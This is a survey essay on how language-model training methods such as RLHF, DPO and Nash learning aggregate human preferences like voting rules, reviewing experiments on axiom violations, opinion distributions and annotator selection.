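Cross-entropy training fits the distribution of answers directly, while the log-score reward uses reinforcement learning on probabilities that the model states after some reasoning. But the two methods have the same idealised optimum, and they produced similar results. Exact-match training moved the model away from the population on all three tests, to about the divergence expected from giving the majority's answer nearly every time. The smaller model showed the same pattern less strongly. On OpinionQA, its divergence rose from 0.066 to 0.104 under the exact-match reward and fell to 0.046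 under the log score.

On two image tasks, exact-match training brought the models closer to human answers, because the untrained models were so far off. When the larger model rated the beauty of photographs, its divergence from human answers was 0.541 before training, 0.296 after exact-match training and 0.104 after log-score training. The prediction about what each loss trains a model toward therefore fit the results better than the simpler claim that exact-match rewards always increase divergence.

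Even the proper losses stopped short of their optimum. Li and colleagues' own method, which splits the population into groups with different beliefs, reached a divergence of 0.020 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.036. An ideal model couldn't improve its prediction for the whole population this way, because the pooled distribution is already the best possible. The extra structure must have helped the network to generalise. (It also used about three times as many generated tokens per question in training.)

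A model can also match the whole population more closely while predicting some groups less accurately. On DICES, cross-entropy training lowered the smaller model's overall divergence from 0.046 to 0.028 but raised its divergence for the worst-predicted demographic group from 0.132 to 0.149.

### Teaching a model a favourite colour

Experiments on preference tuning have tested the theory only indirectly. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who connected reward models with Borda's rule in 2023, compared fitted scores with Borda scores on artificial alternatives arranged along a line. They then used Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements to train a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. The range showed where the two criteria conflicted. Marking down answers with uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that complied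 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. These results concern reward models and don't show how a language model behaves after tuning.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, on the five people's preferences among the three colours. They asked the model to name a favourite colour. For each of 2,048 training examples, they randomly drew two of the colours and one of the people and recorded that person's choice. They then compared ordinary RLHF with a self-play method related to Nash learning.

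| Preferences | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five people, three colours | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose majorities form a cycle | Always one colour | Each colour about a third of the time |

All six results agree with the theory's predictions for a weak penalty, including RLHF's switch from blue to red when green is added to the list. The switch is unlikely to be due to chance, because the gap of 0.305 between the ideal scores for red and blue is several times the expected sampling error.

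In the case of the cycle, chance decided which colour the tuned model named. An ideal reward model would give the three colours equal scores, but with 2,048 comparisons, chance typically leaves a gap of about 0.06 between two fitted scores. A penalty of 0.01 would turn that gap into odds of $e^6$, or about 400 to one. In the published run, chance favoured green, and the tuned model named it every time.

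The experiment uses a single prompt and three one-word answers, and the reward model can easily learn a separate score for each answer. These conditions are about as favourable to the theory as possible. The experiment confirms that the aggregation rules work as described when nothing else interferes.

### Measuring axiom violations on real votes

Holliday and colleagues used real preferences and longer answers from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with rankings of four answers to each of 1,078 prompts. Some prompts have two sets of rankings, one of what people personally prefer and one of what they think is best for the world, so there are 1,399 profiles in total, with about 17 voters each. For the reference model, Holliday and colleagues took the probabilities that three released base models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo) gave to the four answers.

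They first calculated the optimum for each profile without training anything. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ should move at least one per cent of the probability in only 12 to 15 per cent of the profiles that have a finite optimum. In the rest, the votes hardly matter, because the probabilities of whole answers multiply over hundreds of words and the reference model often favours one answer by an enormous factor. Overturning reference odds of $10^{23}$ to one at $\beta=0.1$ would require the less probable answer's fitted score to be 5.3 higher than the other's, which corresponds to 99.5 per cent of people preferring it.

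To test the axioms, Holliday and colleagues looked for profiles in which a single voter could change an answer's probability by at least one percentage point, and measured how often such a change went in the wrong direction. The ranges in the table cover the three base models, with $\beta=0.1$ for DPO and $\beta=0.01$ for Nash learning.

| Violation | Share of profiles that one voter can affect | Share of all profiles |
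|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, Nash learning | 3.5–6.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Involvement, Nash learning | 4.1–10.1% | 0.4–1.1% |
| Involvement, DPO | 13.9–19.6% | 1.2–1.7% |

Monotonicity concerns voters who change their rankings, and involvement concerns voters who join. Holliday and colleagues prefer the larger percentages because they find it little comfort if violations are rare only because votes rarely matter. That is a fair reason when judging the rule itself, but the smaller percentages are more useful to a developer who wants to know how often a tuned model will misbehave. Even those overstate the frequency, because they count a profile if any one of its voters could cause a violation.

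The median violation is modest, a change of between about 5 and 10 percentage points, though that is still a lot for one voter in 17. Some are much larger. In one profile, adding a voter who ranks an answer first lowers that answer's probability under DPO from 87 to 27 per cent. A stronger penalty helps Nash learning, which has no monotonicity violations in these data at penalties of 0.05 or more. DPO's violation rate stays high over a wide range of penalties and reaches 22 per cent at $\beta=0.5$ with one of the models. Making the reference probabilities less extreme made some violations smaller, but every type still occurred.

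Order effects were much more common. At a penalty of 0.01, for at least 18 to 21 per cent of all profiles, Holliday and colleagues could split the voters into two batches so that Nash learning gave different results depending on which batch came first. In the median such case, at least 35 per cent of the probability ended up on different answers. The true rate is probably higher, because they left out the most varied profiles and never separated voters with the same ranking. For a company that tunes in stages, order effects look like a more practical worry than monotonicity.

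### Training on the same votes

All these figures come from formulas, so Holliday and colleagues also trained the models. For each profile where DPO should make a noticeable difference, they fitted a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original network unchanged. There were 154 such profiles for Qwen2.5, 167 for Qwen3 and 199 for Mistral Nemo.

The trained probabilities were very close to the formula, even when tuning had moved them a long way. Of the 67 involvement violations that the formula predicts for these models, 65 also appeared after training (18 of 19 for Qwen2.5, 20 of 21 for Qwen3 and all 27 for Mistral Nemo). This is the best evidence so far that real networks follow the voting rule. But Holliday and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of steps in pilot runs by looking for agreement with the formula. The experiment therefore shows that DPO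 can reach its idealised optimum. A developer who chose the settings on other grounds might stop short of that optimum or overshoot it.

They also trained one adapter for Qwen2.5 on all 154 profiles together, which is closer to normal practice. The match was clearly worse, and the gap tended to be largest where the formula predicted the biggest changes. In some profiles, the model's most probable answer was no longer the formula's top-ranked one. Feedback about one prompt had affected the answers to others, an effect deliberately left out of the theory.

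The Nash learning experiments used Nash-MD, an algorithm that approximates the equilibrium step by step. Most results were close to the formula's predictions, but a few were completely wrong, including cases where the voters strongly supported an answer to which the reference model gave almost no probability. The formula gives that answer a probability near 1, while Nash-MD moved the probability to a different answer that had started out more likely.

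Nash-MD learns from answers the model generates, so an answer it almost never generates has little chance to win. This doesn't seem to fully explain the outliers, because when Holliday and colleagues forced the model to try rare answers more often, the match with the predicted rule often got worse. Changing other settings didn't remove the outliers either.

Holliday and colleagues trained models on two batches of votes in both orders. The order made a large difference in at least a third of the cases where it was predicted to matter, but the formula predicted the size of the difference poorly. Small errors in the first stage changed the starting point for the second.

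These outliers are compatible with the clean results of Maura-Rivero and colleagues because the experiments used different kinds of answers. A pretrained model presumably gives "red", "blue" and "green" a reasonable probability each, so self-play doesn't have to raise an answer from a probability of $10^{-20}$, as it sometimes must when the answers are whole paragraphs. Holliday and colleagues sensibly conclude that the attractive properties of maximal lotteries are a weaker argument for using Nash-MD if Nash-MD doesn't reliably find the lottery.

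### Combining ratings before training

Developers often combine people's judgements before computing the loss. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of doing so. The participants were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated chatbot responses on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85 per cent of the time.

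| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting discards it. But the five datasets also differ in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 examples, while keeping only responses with unanimous ratings leaves roughly 260 responses. This difference in size alone could explain the weak result in the last row.

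The second row is more informative because averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one rating per response, as choosing the first rater does. An average of three ratings preserves some information about intensity that a majority label discards. In another of their tests, reducing the five-point scale to yes or no weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198, which also suggests that information about intensity matters.

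But this experiment measures how much each procedure lowers toxicity, and the rule that lowers it most isn't necessarily the one that represents the raters best. Men in the study rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so a procedure that follows everyone's ratings faithfully might well tolerate more of what one group finds offensive. The results show that the way developers combine labels has a large effect on the trained model, but not which voting rule each of the five procedures follows.

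The same study also varied the voters. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, on the same scale as the table. Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness produced scores for that quality 0.049 higher than training on conservatives' ratings. So changing the profile changed the result, as it should under any reasonable rule. But switching from a majority vote to keeping every rating had more than twice the effect (0.084) of the difference between men's and women's ratings, which suggests that how ratings are combined deserves at least as much attention as who provides them.

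### Short lists, invented languages and small models

The lists of answers in these tuning experiments are very short. Four answers make six pairs, and a CoVal voter who ranks all four judges every pair. A thousand answers would make 499,500 pairs, almost all of them unjudged. The trained model would have to fill in the missing votes by generalising, and experiments with complete rankings can't show how well it would do this. Short lists also make some of the predicted problems hard to observe. Liu and colleagues predict near-certain cycles only as the number of answers grows, and one-word colours have few paraphrases.

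An invented language has the opposite problem of being too tidy. The simulated authors in Betz and Richardson's experiment are honest, write equally often, and share the same vocabulary and style. The experiment can therefore test whether a network averages opinions when the text gives no clues about who is speaking. It can't show how quickly a network picks up clues about an author in ordinary prose, even though the weights in the linear pool depend on this. Betz and Richardson suggest adding a true ranking of the items to measure how the authors' accuracy and diversity affect what the model learns.

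The effect of network size is harder to predict. Nearly all of the trained networks have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and some results changed with scale even within that range. On one corpus, Krestnikov's networks began to favour correct answers only at 86 million parameters, and Li and colleagues' larger model moved further from the population under the exact-match reward than their smaller one did. Scale could also increase or reduce the interference between prompts. A larger network might keep 154 sets of votes apart more easily than Qwen2.5 did, which would bring each answer closer to the formula, or it might detect more of what the prompts have in common and blend their votes even further.

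## Evidence from released models and real text

Released models learn from text and comparisons that no experimenter arranged. The pooling theory still predicts that, before preference tuning, a model's answers to a contested question will reflect the mix of views in its corpus, weighted towards authors likely to have written something like the prompt. The answers may not match the mix of views in any country, since many people hold opinions without publishing them.

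### Comparing a model with its corpus

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* with 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. Xu and colleagues searched five large training corpora for documents containing each case's keywords and used Llama 3 70B to score each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5. They converted the average score into a probability to represent the corpus's leaning. They then asked each of eight tuned models every survey question 30 times and counted the answers.

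Two OLMo models provide the cleanest comparison, because their developer trained them on Dolma, a corpus that anyone can inspect. Across the cases, their answers correlated with Dolma's leanings at 0.63 and 0.57, significantly more strongly than with the survey groups' answers. Dolma's leanings can differ widely from public opinion. The 150 Dolma documents about *Jones v. Mississippi*, a case on life sentences for juvenile offenders, scored an average of 4.01 in favour of the decision, but only 29 per cent of the public agreed with it.

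The other models make the result harder to interpret. GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also resembled Dolma and two other corpora more than it resembled the survey groups. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its real corpus, and at 0.48 with Democrats, but chance could explain the difference. T0 correlated significantly only with the surveyed public. The study therefore gives better evidence that models resemble web text in general than that each one resembles its own corpus. All eight models had also had some tuning, so the study does not directly test the prediction about pretraining.

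In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances of models and their training corpora on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. They chose three model families with separate corpora (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and included base models, which have had only pretraining. They calculated a corpus's stance by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones, then dividing by the total of both. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to every version.

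The base version of OLMo 3 had a correlation of 0.92 with its main corpus, and Falcon 2 had a correlation of 0.88 with its own. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not significant, and many of its answers were unusable. The match in OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 appeared before any preference tuning, as the theory predicts. But each correlation was calculated from only eight points, and the corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own.

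Correlation is also a weaker test than the theory allows. If the shares of text in favour of three policies are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the linear pool would support the policies with those same probabilities. A model that supported them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would differ from the pool, but its correlation with the shares would still be 1. Both studies also weight every retrieved document equally, while an ideal model would give more weight to authors who were likely to have written the survey prompt.

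Ceron and colleagues found less political text in OLMo 3's tuning data than in its pretraining data, but the political text in the tuning data leaned further left. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main corpus, 6.3 to 1 in the demonstrations and 4.5 to 1 in the preference pairs. The tuned models' stances were on the same side as the base model's, but stronger. The one-sided demonstrations could explain this difference, but so could the base model's trouble with the question format, because random answers pull a measured stance towards zero.

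### Sampling opinions and stating them

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA benchmark in 2023 from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, to compare language models' opinions with the public's. They found that base models came closer to the public's answers than tuned models did. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three matched pairs of base and tuned models on 59 questions about the economy from Pew's data. They had each model answer many times as an individual and tallied the answers. They also asked each model to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

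The table shows the average distance from the real answers, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. An even spread over the four options has a distance of 0.271.

| Models | Sampled, base | Sampled, tuned | Stated, base | Stated, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
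| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Tuning made the sampled answers much worse, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Yet tuning improved the stated percentages in two of the three pairs. It had evidently not erased what the models had learned about the spread of opinion, but the sampled answers no longer showed it.

The base models did not match the public well either. By this measure they did about as well as an even spread, though they did clearly better than that on a measure that gives credit for near misses on an ordered scale. They also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. Pooling could still produce an imperfect match, because the people who write about economics online are not a random sample of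 Americans, and because Pew collected its answers in 2019, years before the models' training data end.

The effect of tuning depends on how much people disagree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pairs of models on questions from 20 datasets, using a score that is 100 for a perfect match with human answers and 0 for an even spread. When the questions were grouped by how divided people were, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed and lowered it where they were most divided. The change in score fell almost in a straight line as disagreement increased ($r=-0.94$), and crossed zero at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 between two options.

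Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the direction of the KL divergence. In their account, pretraining spreads probability over everything people write, while RLHF concentrates it on high-reward answers. This fits the idealised optima. However, they measured the base models' opinions from the probabilities of the answer letters and the tuned models' opinions by asking them to state percentages. RLHF's formula describes the probabilities of a model's answers, and a sentence containing percentages is a different kind of answer from a letter, so the test doesn't measure the concentration the formula predicts.

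### When the answers narrow

If preference tuning narrowed the answers by running a vote, the narrowing should begin when the comparisons enter training. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tulu 3, an openly released series of tuned models. Each prompt described a real respondent to the World Values Survey and asked the model to answer as that person. Across six questions and twelve countries, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human ones:

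| Stage | Spread relative to humans |
|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 |
| After fine-tuning on demonstrations | 0.59 |
| After DPO | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 |

Nearly all the narrowing came from the demonstrations, and DPO slightly reversed it, so a voting rule applied to comparisons can't be the main cause in this model. Fine-tuning on demonstrations pools the demonstrators' answers, and that pool will be narrow if the demonstrators all write in the same approved style.

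The sizes of these ratios need careful interpretation because Ziaei always took the model's most probable answer, so all the spread comes from differences between the described people. Ziaei calculated that even the best possible single guess from each description would keep only about 0.31 of the human spread. The base model also received a different prompt format from the tuned ones. However, taking the most probable answer doesn't obviously explain why the loss was uneven across countries. After the first tuning stage, the ratio was 0.81 for five Western countries and 0.43 for the other seven, although the base model had shown no gap.

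Ziaei also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with GRPO. One version rewarded each answer according to its frequency among people in the same country. Giving the most common answer maximises that reward, and the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Another version rewarded matching an individual's answer, with a penalty that depended on how far off the model was. That reward should also favour common answers, but the spread was still 0.70 after training, perhaps because single answers were too noisy a signal.

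Other measurements give mixed evidence on how general the narrowing is. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports one of the largest effects. It sampled ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and clustered them by shared word pairs. The base version of Qwen3 14B averaged 9.26 clusters per question and the tuned version 3.58, though these clusters partly reflect wording. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared models before and after their safety alignment was removed. Removing it raised the relative variance of the answers from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. Removing alignment doesn't restore the base model, so these results don't refute the comparisons of matched base and tuned models, but they are evidence against alignment having the same effect on every model.

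### Writing a person as a mixture of models

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked whether pooling several models' answers can reproduce one person's. They took individual respondents from OpinionQA and the answer distributions of its nine models. For each person, they fitted non-negative weights to the models on some questions and tested the weighted combination on others. The best combination consistently predicted people's answers better than the best single model did, and the error generally fell as they added models.

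This is weaker evidence of shared opinions than it looks, because a mixture can have lower error just by spreading probability across the answers. On a question with four options, an even spread has only three eighths of the squared error of a prediction that puts all its probability on a wrong answer. Blending several overconfident models can therefore reduce error even if none of them resembles the person. The result also concerns how to combine finished models, so it doesn't show that the opinions of the person or people like her had any particular weight in training them.

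### Who supplies the comparisons

In preference tuning, the pooling weights depend on which annotators developers hire, what they ask them and how many people judge each item. Developers publish little about any of these choices. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that developers disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate how well deployed systems reflect a plurality of views. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) writes that pipelines differ strikingly in how they select, instruct and check annotators, and that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none.

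The number of judges varies widely even in research data, from about three per response in Ali and colleagues' study to about 17 per profile in CoVal. When developers keep only the majority's label, the number of judges can affect which answer wins.

Filtering annotators for quality also changes whose votes count. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data. This flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Dropping these annotators may therefore change the verdict as well as clean the data, whereas removing purely random noise should mostly make the averages more precise.

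The instructions given to annotators affect what their labels record. Coyne distinguishes between asking annotators which answer best fits company policy, whether most people would find an answer offensive, and whether the system should be able to produce it. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer a frank answer, but all 100 believe that company policy favours a cautious one. The frank answer gets 70 per cent of the labels if the developers ask for personal preferences and none if they ask about policy. Some developers check annotators against "gold" labels that they wrote themselves. If they remove annotators who often disagree with those labels, the developers' opinions gain weight without appearing in the data as votes.

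### Several rules behind the same answers

Even full disclosure of the training data would leave some questions open, because different rules often produce the same output. All 32 court cases offer two options, and when everyone votes on a pair, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries all favour the majority's choice. A model's answers to such questions therefore can't show which of these rules its tuning followed. A model may also turn a 60 to 40 split into near-certainty because it was trained with an exact-match reward, because its demonstrators followed a house style, or because it is running at a low temperature.

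The linear and logarithmic pools are just as hard to tell apart. For the two authors in the earlier example, they differ by only five percentage points, and changing the prompt can easily shift a model's probabilities by more than that. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided using the probabilities of answer letters because the order of the options affects them. Ziaei found that GPT-4o gave the same answer for every respondent when asked whether a man may be justified in beating his wife, although Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale from "never" to "always". Much of the variety came back when Ziaei asked GPT-4o for a distribution of answers and sampled from it.

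To identify the rule behind a tuned model, researchers would need prompts with at least three answers, the annotators' rankings of all the answers, and the reference model's probabilities. CoVal supplies such rankings, but Holliday and colleagues used them to tune models with settings they controlled.

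## Whether training has voters, ballots and alternatives

CoVal looks like an election, because about 17 people rank the same four answers to each prompt. Most training data don't have this structure. People who wrote web pages never agreed to vote, an annotator sees only two of the practically endless possible answers, and the developers decide how her choice is used. Critics can therefore object that training has no voters, ballots or list of alternatives, and that calling it a voting rule is a loose metaphor.

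### Authors and annotators as voters

Voters use ballots to state what they want. People who write web pages may instead be quoting an opponent, joking or arguing a side for money, and each influences the model in proportion to how much they write. An annotator may be following instructions rather than stating a preference.

One reply is that an aggregation rule doesn't need voters. Barberà and Bossert (2021), in *Opinion Aggregation*, define an opinion as an ordered pair $(x,y)$, meaning that $x$ is better than $y$ in some sense. The data are the numbers $o(x,y)$ of times each opinion occurs. The opinions may come from one person or many, and the same person may contribute both $(x,y)$ and $(y,x)$. Borda's rule then ranks the options by wins minus losses:

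$$b(x)=\sum_{z\neq x}\big[o(x,z)-o(z,x)\big].$$

Barberà and Bossert prove that this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms, none of which refers to people. The central axiom, opinion cancellation, requires the result to stay the same if we replace the opinions $(x,y)$ and $(y,z)$ with the single opinion $(x,z)$. Rules that give other weights to first, second and third places violate opinion cancellation, because they depend on which opinions make up one person's ranking. Barberà and Bossert also prove a similar theorem for majority rule.

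Reward models don't quite follow this version of Borda's rule, however. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 900 of 1,000, and nobody compares A with C. Ranking by wins minus losses puts B first with 780, ahead of A with 20 and C with −800. A Bradley–Terry model can match both vote shares exactly by scoring A 0.41 above B and B 2.20 above C, which puts A first. In that fit, B's 900 wins affect only how far C is placed below B. The two methods always produce the same ranking if every pair is compared equally often, but real comparison data are seldom so even.

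Counting opinions also gives more influence to people who supply more of them. Barberà and Bossert adopt the principle of Morales, who defended Borda's method in 1797, that all opinions count equally, no matter who holds them. Under this principle, an annotator who labels 900 pairs has nine times the influence of one who labels 100. Developers could even this out by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator supplied, but they would need to know who supplied each label, and a rule that only counts opinions doesn't use that information.

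Some axioms also lose their meaning without voters. In the earlier DPO example, a newcomer who ranks A first, then C, then B lowers A's probability. If three different people had supplied the same three comparisons, the probabilities would change in the same way, but no voter would have hurt her own favourite by supporting it. Most annotators supply separate comparisons rather than full rankings, so this failure is easier to define for CoVal than for ordinary preference data.

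The voters can also be written principles instead of people. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy consider principles that each rank answers by a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. With these two principles, unanimity requires that an answer score higher than another if it is both more helpful and less harmful. They consider this axiom more realistic for a few principles than for a large group of raters, who will rarely all agree.

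The objection about instructions is harder to answer, because the annotators' role affects which axioms are reasonable. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In one, annotators may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. Their disagreements are then errors, and unanimity is not a reasonable axiom, because the developers should overrule the whole panel if it has misread the company's policy.

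Annotators may instead provide evidence, which is judged by its accuracy. If three independent annotators are each right about a factual question 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78 per cent of the time. Annotators' labels are votes in the ordinary sense only in the third role, where annotators have some authority to decide how the system behaves. Coyne thinks this role requires a representative panel and developers who have agreed to be bound by the panel's decisions.

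The identities hold in all three cases because they depend only on the labels and the loss. But a proof that training violates a voting axiom is a criticism only if the axiom makes sense for the role the labels play.

### Elections without a list of candidates

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the usual setting of voting theory with preference tuning:

| | Voting theory | Preference tuning |
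|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | All possible prompts and answers, of which people see a sample |
| Input | Often a full ranking from every voter | Comparisons of a few answers, with no guarantee about who judges which |
| Result | One winner or a small set of winners | A score for any answer, including new ones |
| Test of success | Axioms, or average utility | Performance on all possible prompts and answers |

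According to Halpern and colleagues, a preference model has to generalise from the answers people judged to other answers, from the chosen prompts to other prompts, and from the annotators to the wider population of users. An election official, by contrast, only has to count the ballots cast.

Sampling theory covers the step from annotators to users if the annotators are a random sample of users. For example, if 60 per cent of users prefer one answer to another, most members of a random panel of 17 will prefer the less popular answer about 20 per cent of the time, and a larger panel will err less often. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) extends this kind of reasoning to a mechanism that sees only a finite sample of person-issue pairs, and derives results about how well its decisions generalise. The steps to new answers and prompts also depend on which texts the model treats as similar,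 and no rule for counting votes determines that.

Dai and Fleisig respond by changing the definition of a voting rule. They represent each prompt-answer pair as a list of numbers $a$ and define a rule as a function $f$ that scores any such list. Person $i$ has her own weights $\theta_i$ and values the answer at $\langle\theta_i,a\rangle$. They can then state axioms that cover answers and people outside the data. Unanimity, for example, requires $f(a)-f(a')>\varepsilon$ whenever everyone in the population values $a$ above $a'$ by more than $\varepsilon$.

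Their version of the Condorcet axiom is flawed because it depends on average utility rather than on majorities. It requires $f(a)-f(a')>\varepsilon$ whenever the average of $\langle\theta_i,a-a'\rangle$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Suppose two people value $a$ above $a'$ by 1 and a third values $a'$ above $a$ by 3. The average favours $a'$, so the axiom requires the rule to go against the majority. If the third person preferred $a'$ by only 1, the average would favour $a$, but each person would still make the same choice. So when people always choose the answer they like better, no rule based only on their choices can satisfy this axiom. Replacing the average with the share of people who prefer $a$ would fix the definition.

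Dai and Fleisig also doubt that some axioms apply, such as the requirement that an option most people rank first must win, since a reward model gives scores and doesn't pick a winner. But the tuned model does pick one, or nearly so, as it did when it answered "red" almost every time. Halpern and colleagues point out that the tuned model is what matters, and that a reward model with good aggregation properties doesn't guarantee a tuned model with the same properties. The axiom therefore still makes sense, but we have to apply it to the tuned model.

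It is also better to treat each prompt as a separate election than to make every prompt-answer pair a candidate in one election, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the ideal tuned model, so the votes don't determine whether a good poem for one prompt should score higher than a correct sum for another.

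*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead describes the alternatives as complete settings of a model's parameters. It reformulates the problem in terms of a model's impact, which allows it to use results from linear social choice, the theory of rewards that are linear in fixed features. Training does end by selecting one such setting, but the annotators compare answers rather than whole models.

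This objection limits the claim. For most of users' prompts, nobody has voted on any answer. Training aggregates the comparisons it has and extends the result to other cases, and only the aggregation is a voting rule in the usual sense. Dai and Fleisig treat aggregation and generalisation as two subproblems, but developers can't solve them separately. The features that let a reward model score new answers can also make it rank answers people have already compared against everyone's wishes, as in the failures of unanimity discussed earlier.

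### Models that miss the optimum

A real network rarely reaches the idealised optimum. Its architecture and optimiser affect where training ends, and a judgement about one answer also affects similar answers. Holliday and colleagues leave out these effects to isolate how a method combines preferences. They checked all their mathematical results in the proof assistant Lean, so the remaining question is how far the results apply to trained models.

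The abstraction is clearly legitimate for judging the aggregation principle. Holliday and colleagues quote two reactions to a voting rule that violates an axiom. One is that the violation matters only if it happens often. The other is that it reveals a flaw in how the rule picks winners, which casts doubt on its choices even in cases without a violation. Only the first depends on how often trained models go wrong. Holliday and colleagues think the violations should make us humbler about how well DPO and Nash learning align models with people's preferences, but they don't conclude that either method is fundamentally misconceived.

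Another use of the theory is to predict a trained model's behaviour, which works only if feedback on one prompt has little effect on the model's responses to others. Holliday and colleagues' predictions were clearly more accurate for models tuned on one prompt than for a model tuned on 154.

Pooling votes across prompts does no harm if opinion divides the same way on all of them, because the shares stay the same. But suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer a frank answer on nine tenths of medical questions, and only 20 per cent do on the remaining tenth. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart treats them as one election, in which the share preferring frankness is $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.2=0.65$. So it will favour frank answers to all the questions, even though a four-to-one majority prefers otherwise on the last tenth.

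Favourable results, such as the guarantee of unanimity, are the riskiest to carry over. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail even with a single voter. In a version of their example, three answers have two features each:

| Answer | Features | Voter's value |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 |

The voter's weights are 0.5 and 1, so she ranks a first, c second and b last. If the squares of the reward's two weights must add up to 1, the logistic loss is lowest with weights of about 0.998 and 0.06, because the large gap between a and the others matters most to the fit. Answer c then gets a score of about −0.09 and falls below b, although the only voter prefers c.

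There is no disagreement to aggregate here, so the limit on the weights must be the cause. With several voters, disagreement has the same effect as the explicit limit. A real reward model that violates unanimity may therefore be implementing a good voting rule poorly.

### Whether the label is trivial

If almost any procedure counts as a voting rule, calling training one adds nothing. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows how little this label requires. It describes an AI system as a function $f(X,P_1,\dots,P_n)=Y$, where $X$ is the user's input, $P_i$ is what stakeholder $i$ has asked for, and $Y$ is the output. For a fixed input, this is a social choice function. A system that ignores every $P_i$ also fits the definition. It even satisfies anonymity, the axiom that everyone must count equally, because no stakeholder has any influence.

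More specific claims do exclude possibilities, so anyone can check them. For example, if a reward model with separate scores follows Borda's rule, then two groups with the same Borda totals must produce the same ranking, however much their majorities differ.

An and Du answer the charge of triviality by saying that the equivalence is "not merely rhetorical", because known problems of voting rules, such as sensitivity to clones, carry over to alignment. This is a good standard for the voting label, which is useful if it helps researchers find failures they would otherwise have missed and those failures then appear in trained models.

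The effect of adding green to the list of colours passes this test. Maura-Rivero and colleagues predicted the effect from a known weakness of Borda's rule, and it appeared in a tuned model. A developer who tracked only the average loss would have had no reason to run the experiment.

The clone example also passes the test, with a reservation. Developers already have other reasons to remove duplicates, but they might not expect a second film suggestion to help the hiking suggestion. Procaccia and colleagues looked for this effect because voting theorists knew of it. They found it, but only with near-copies they had added themselves.

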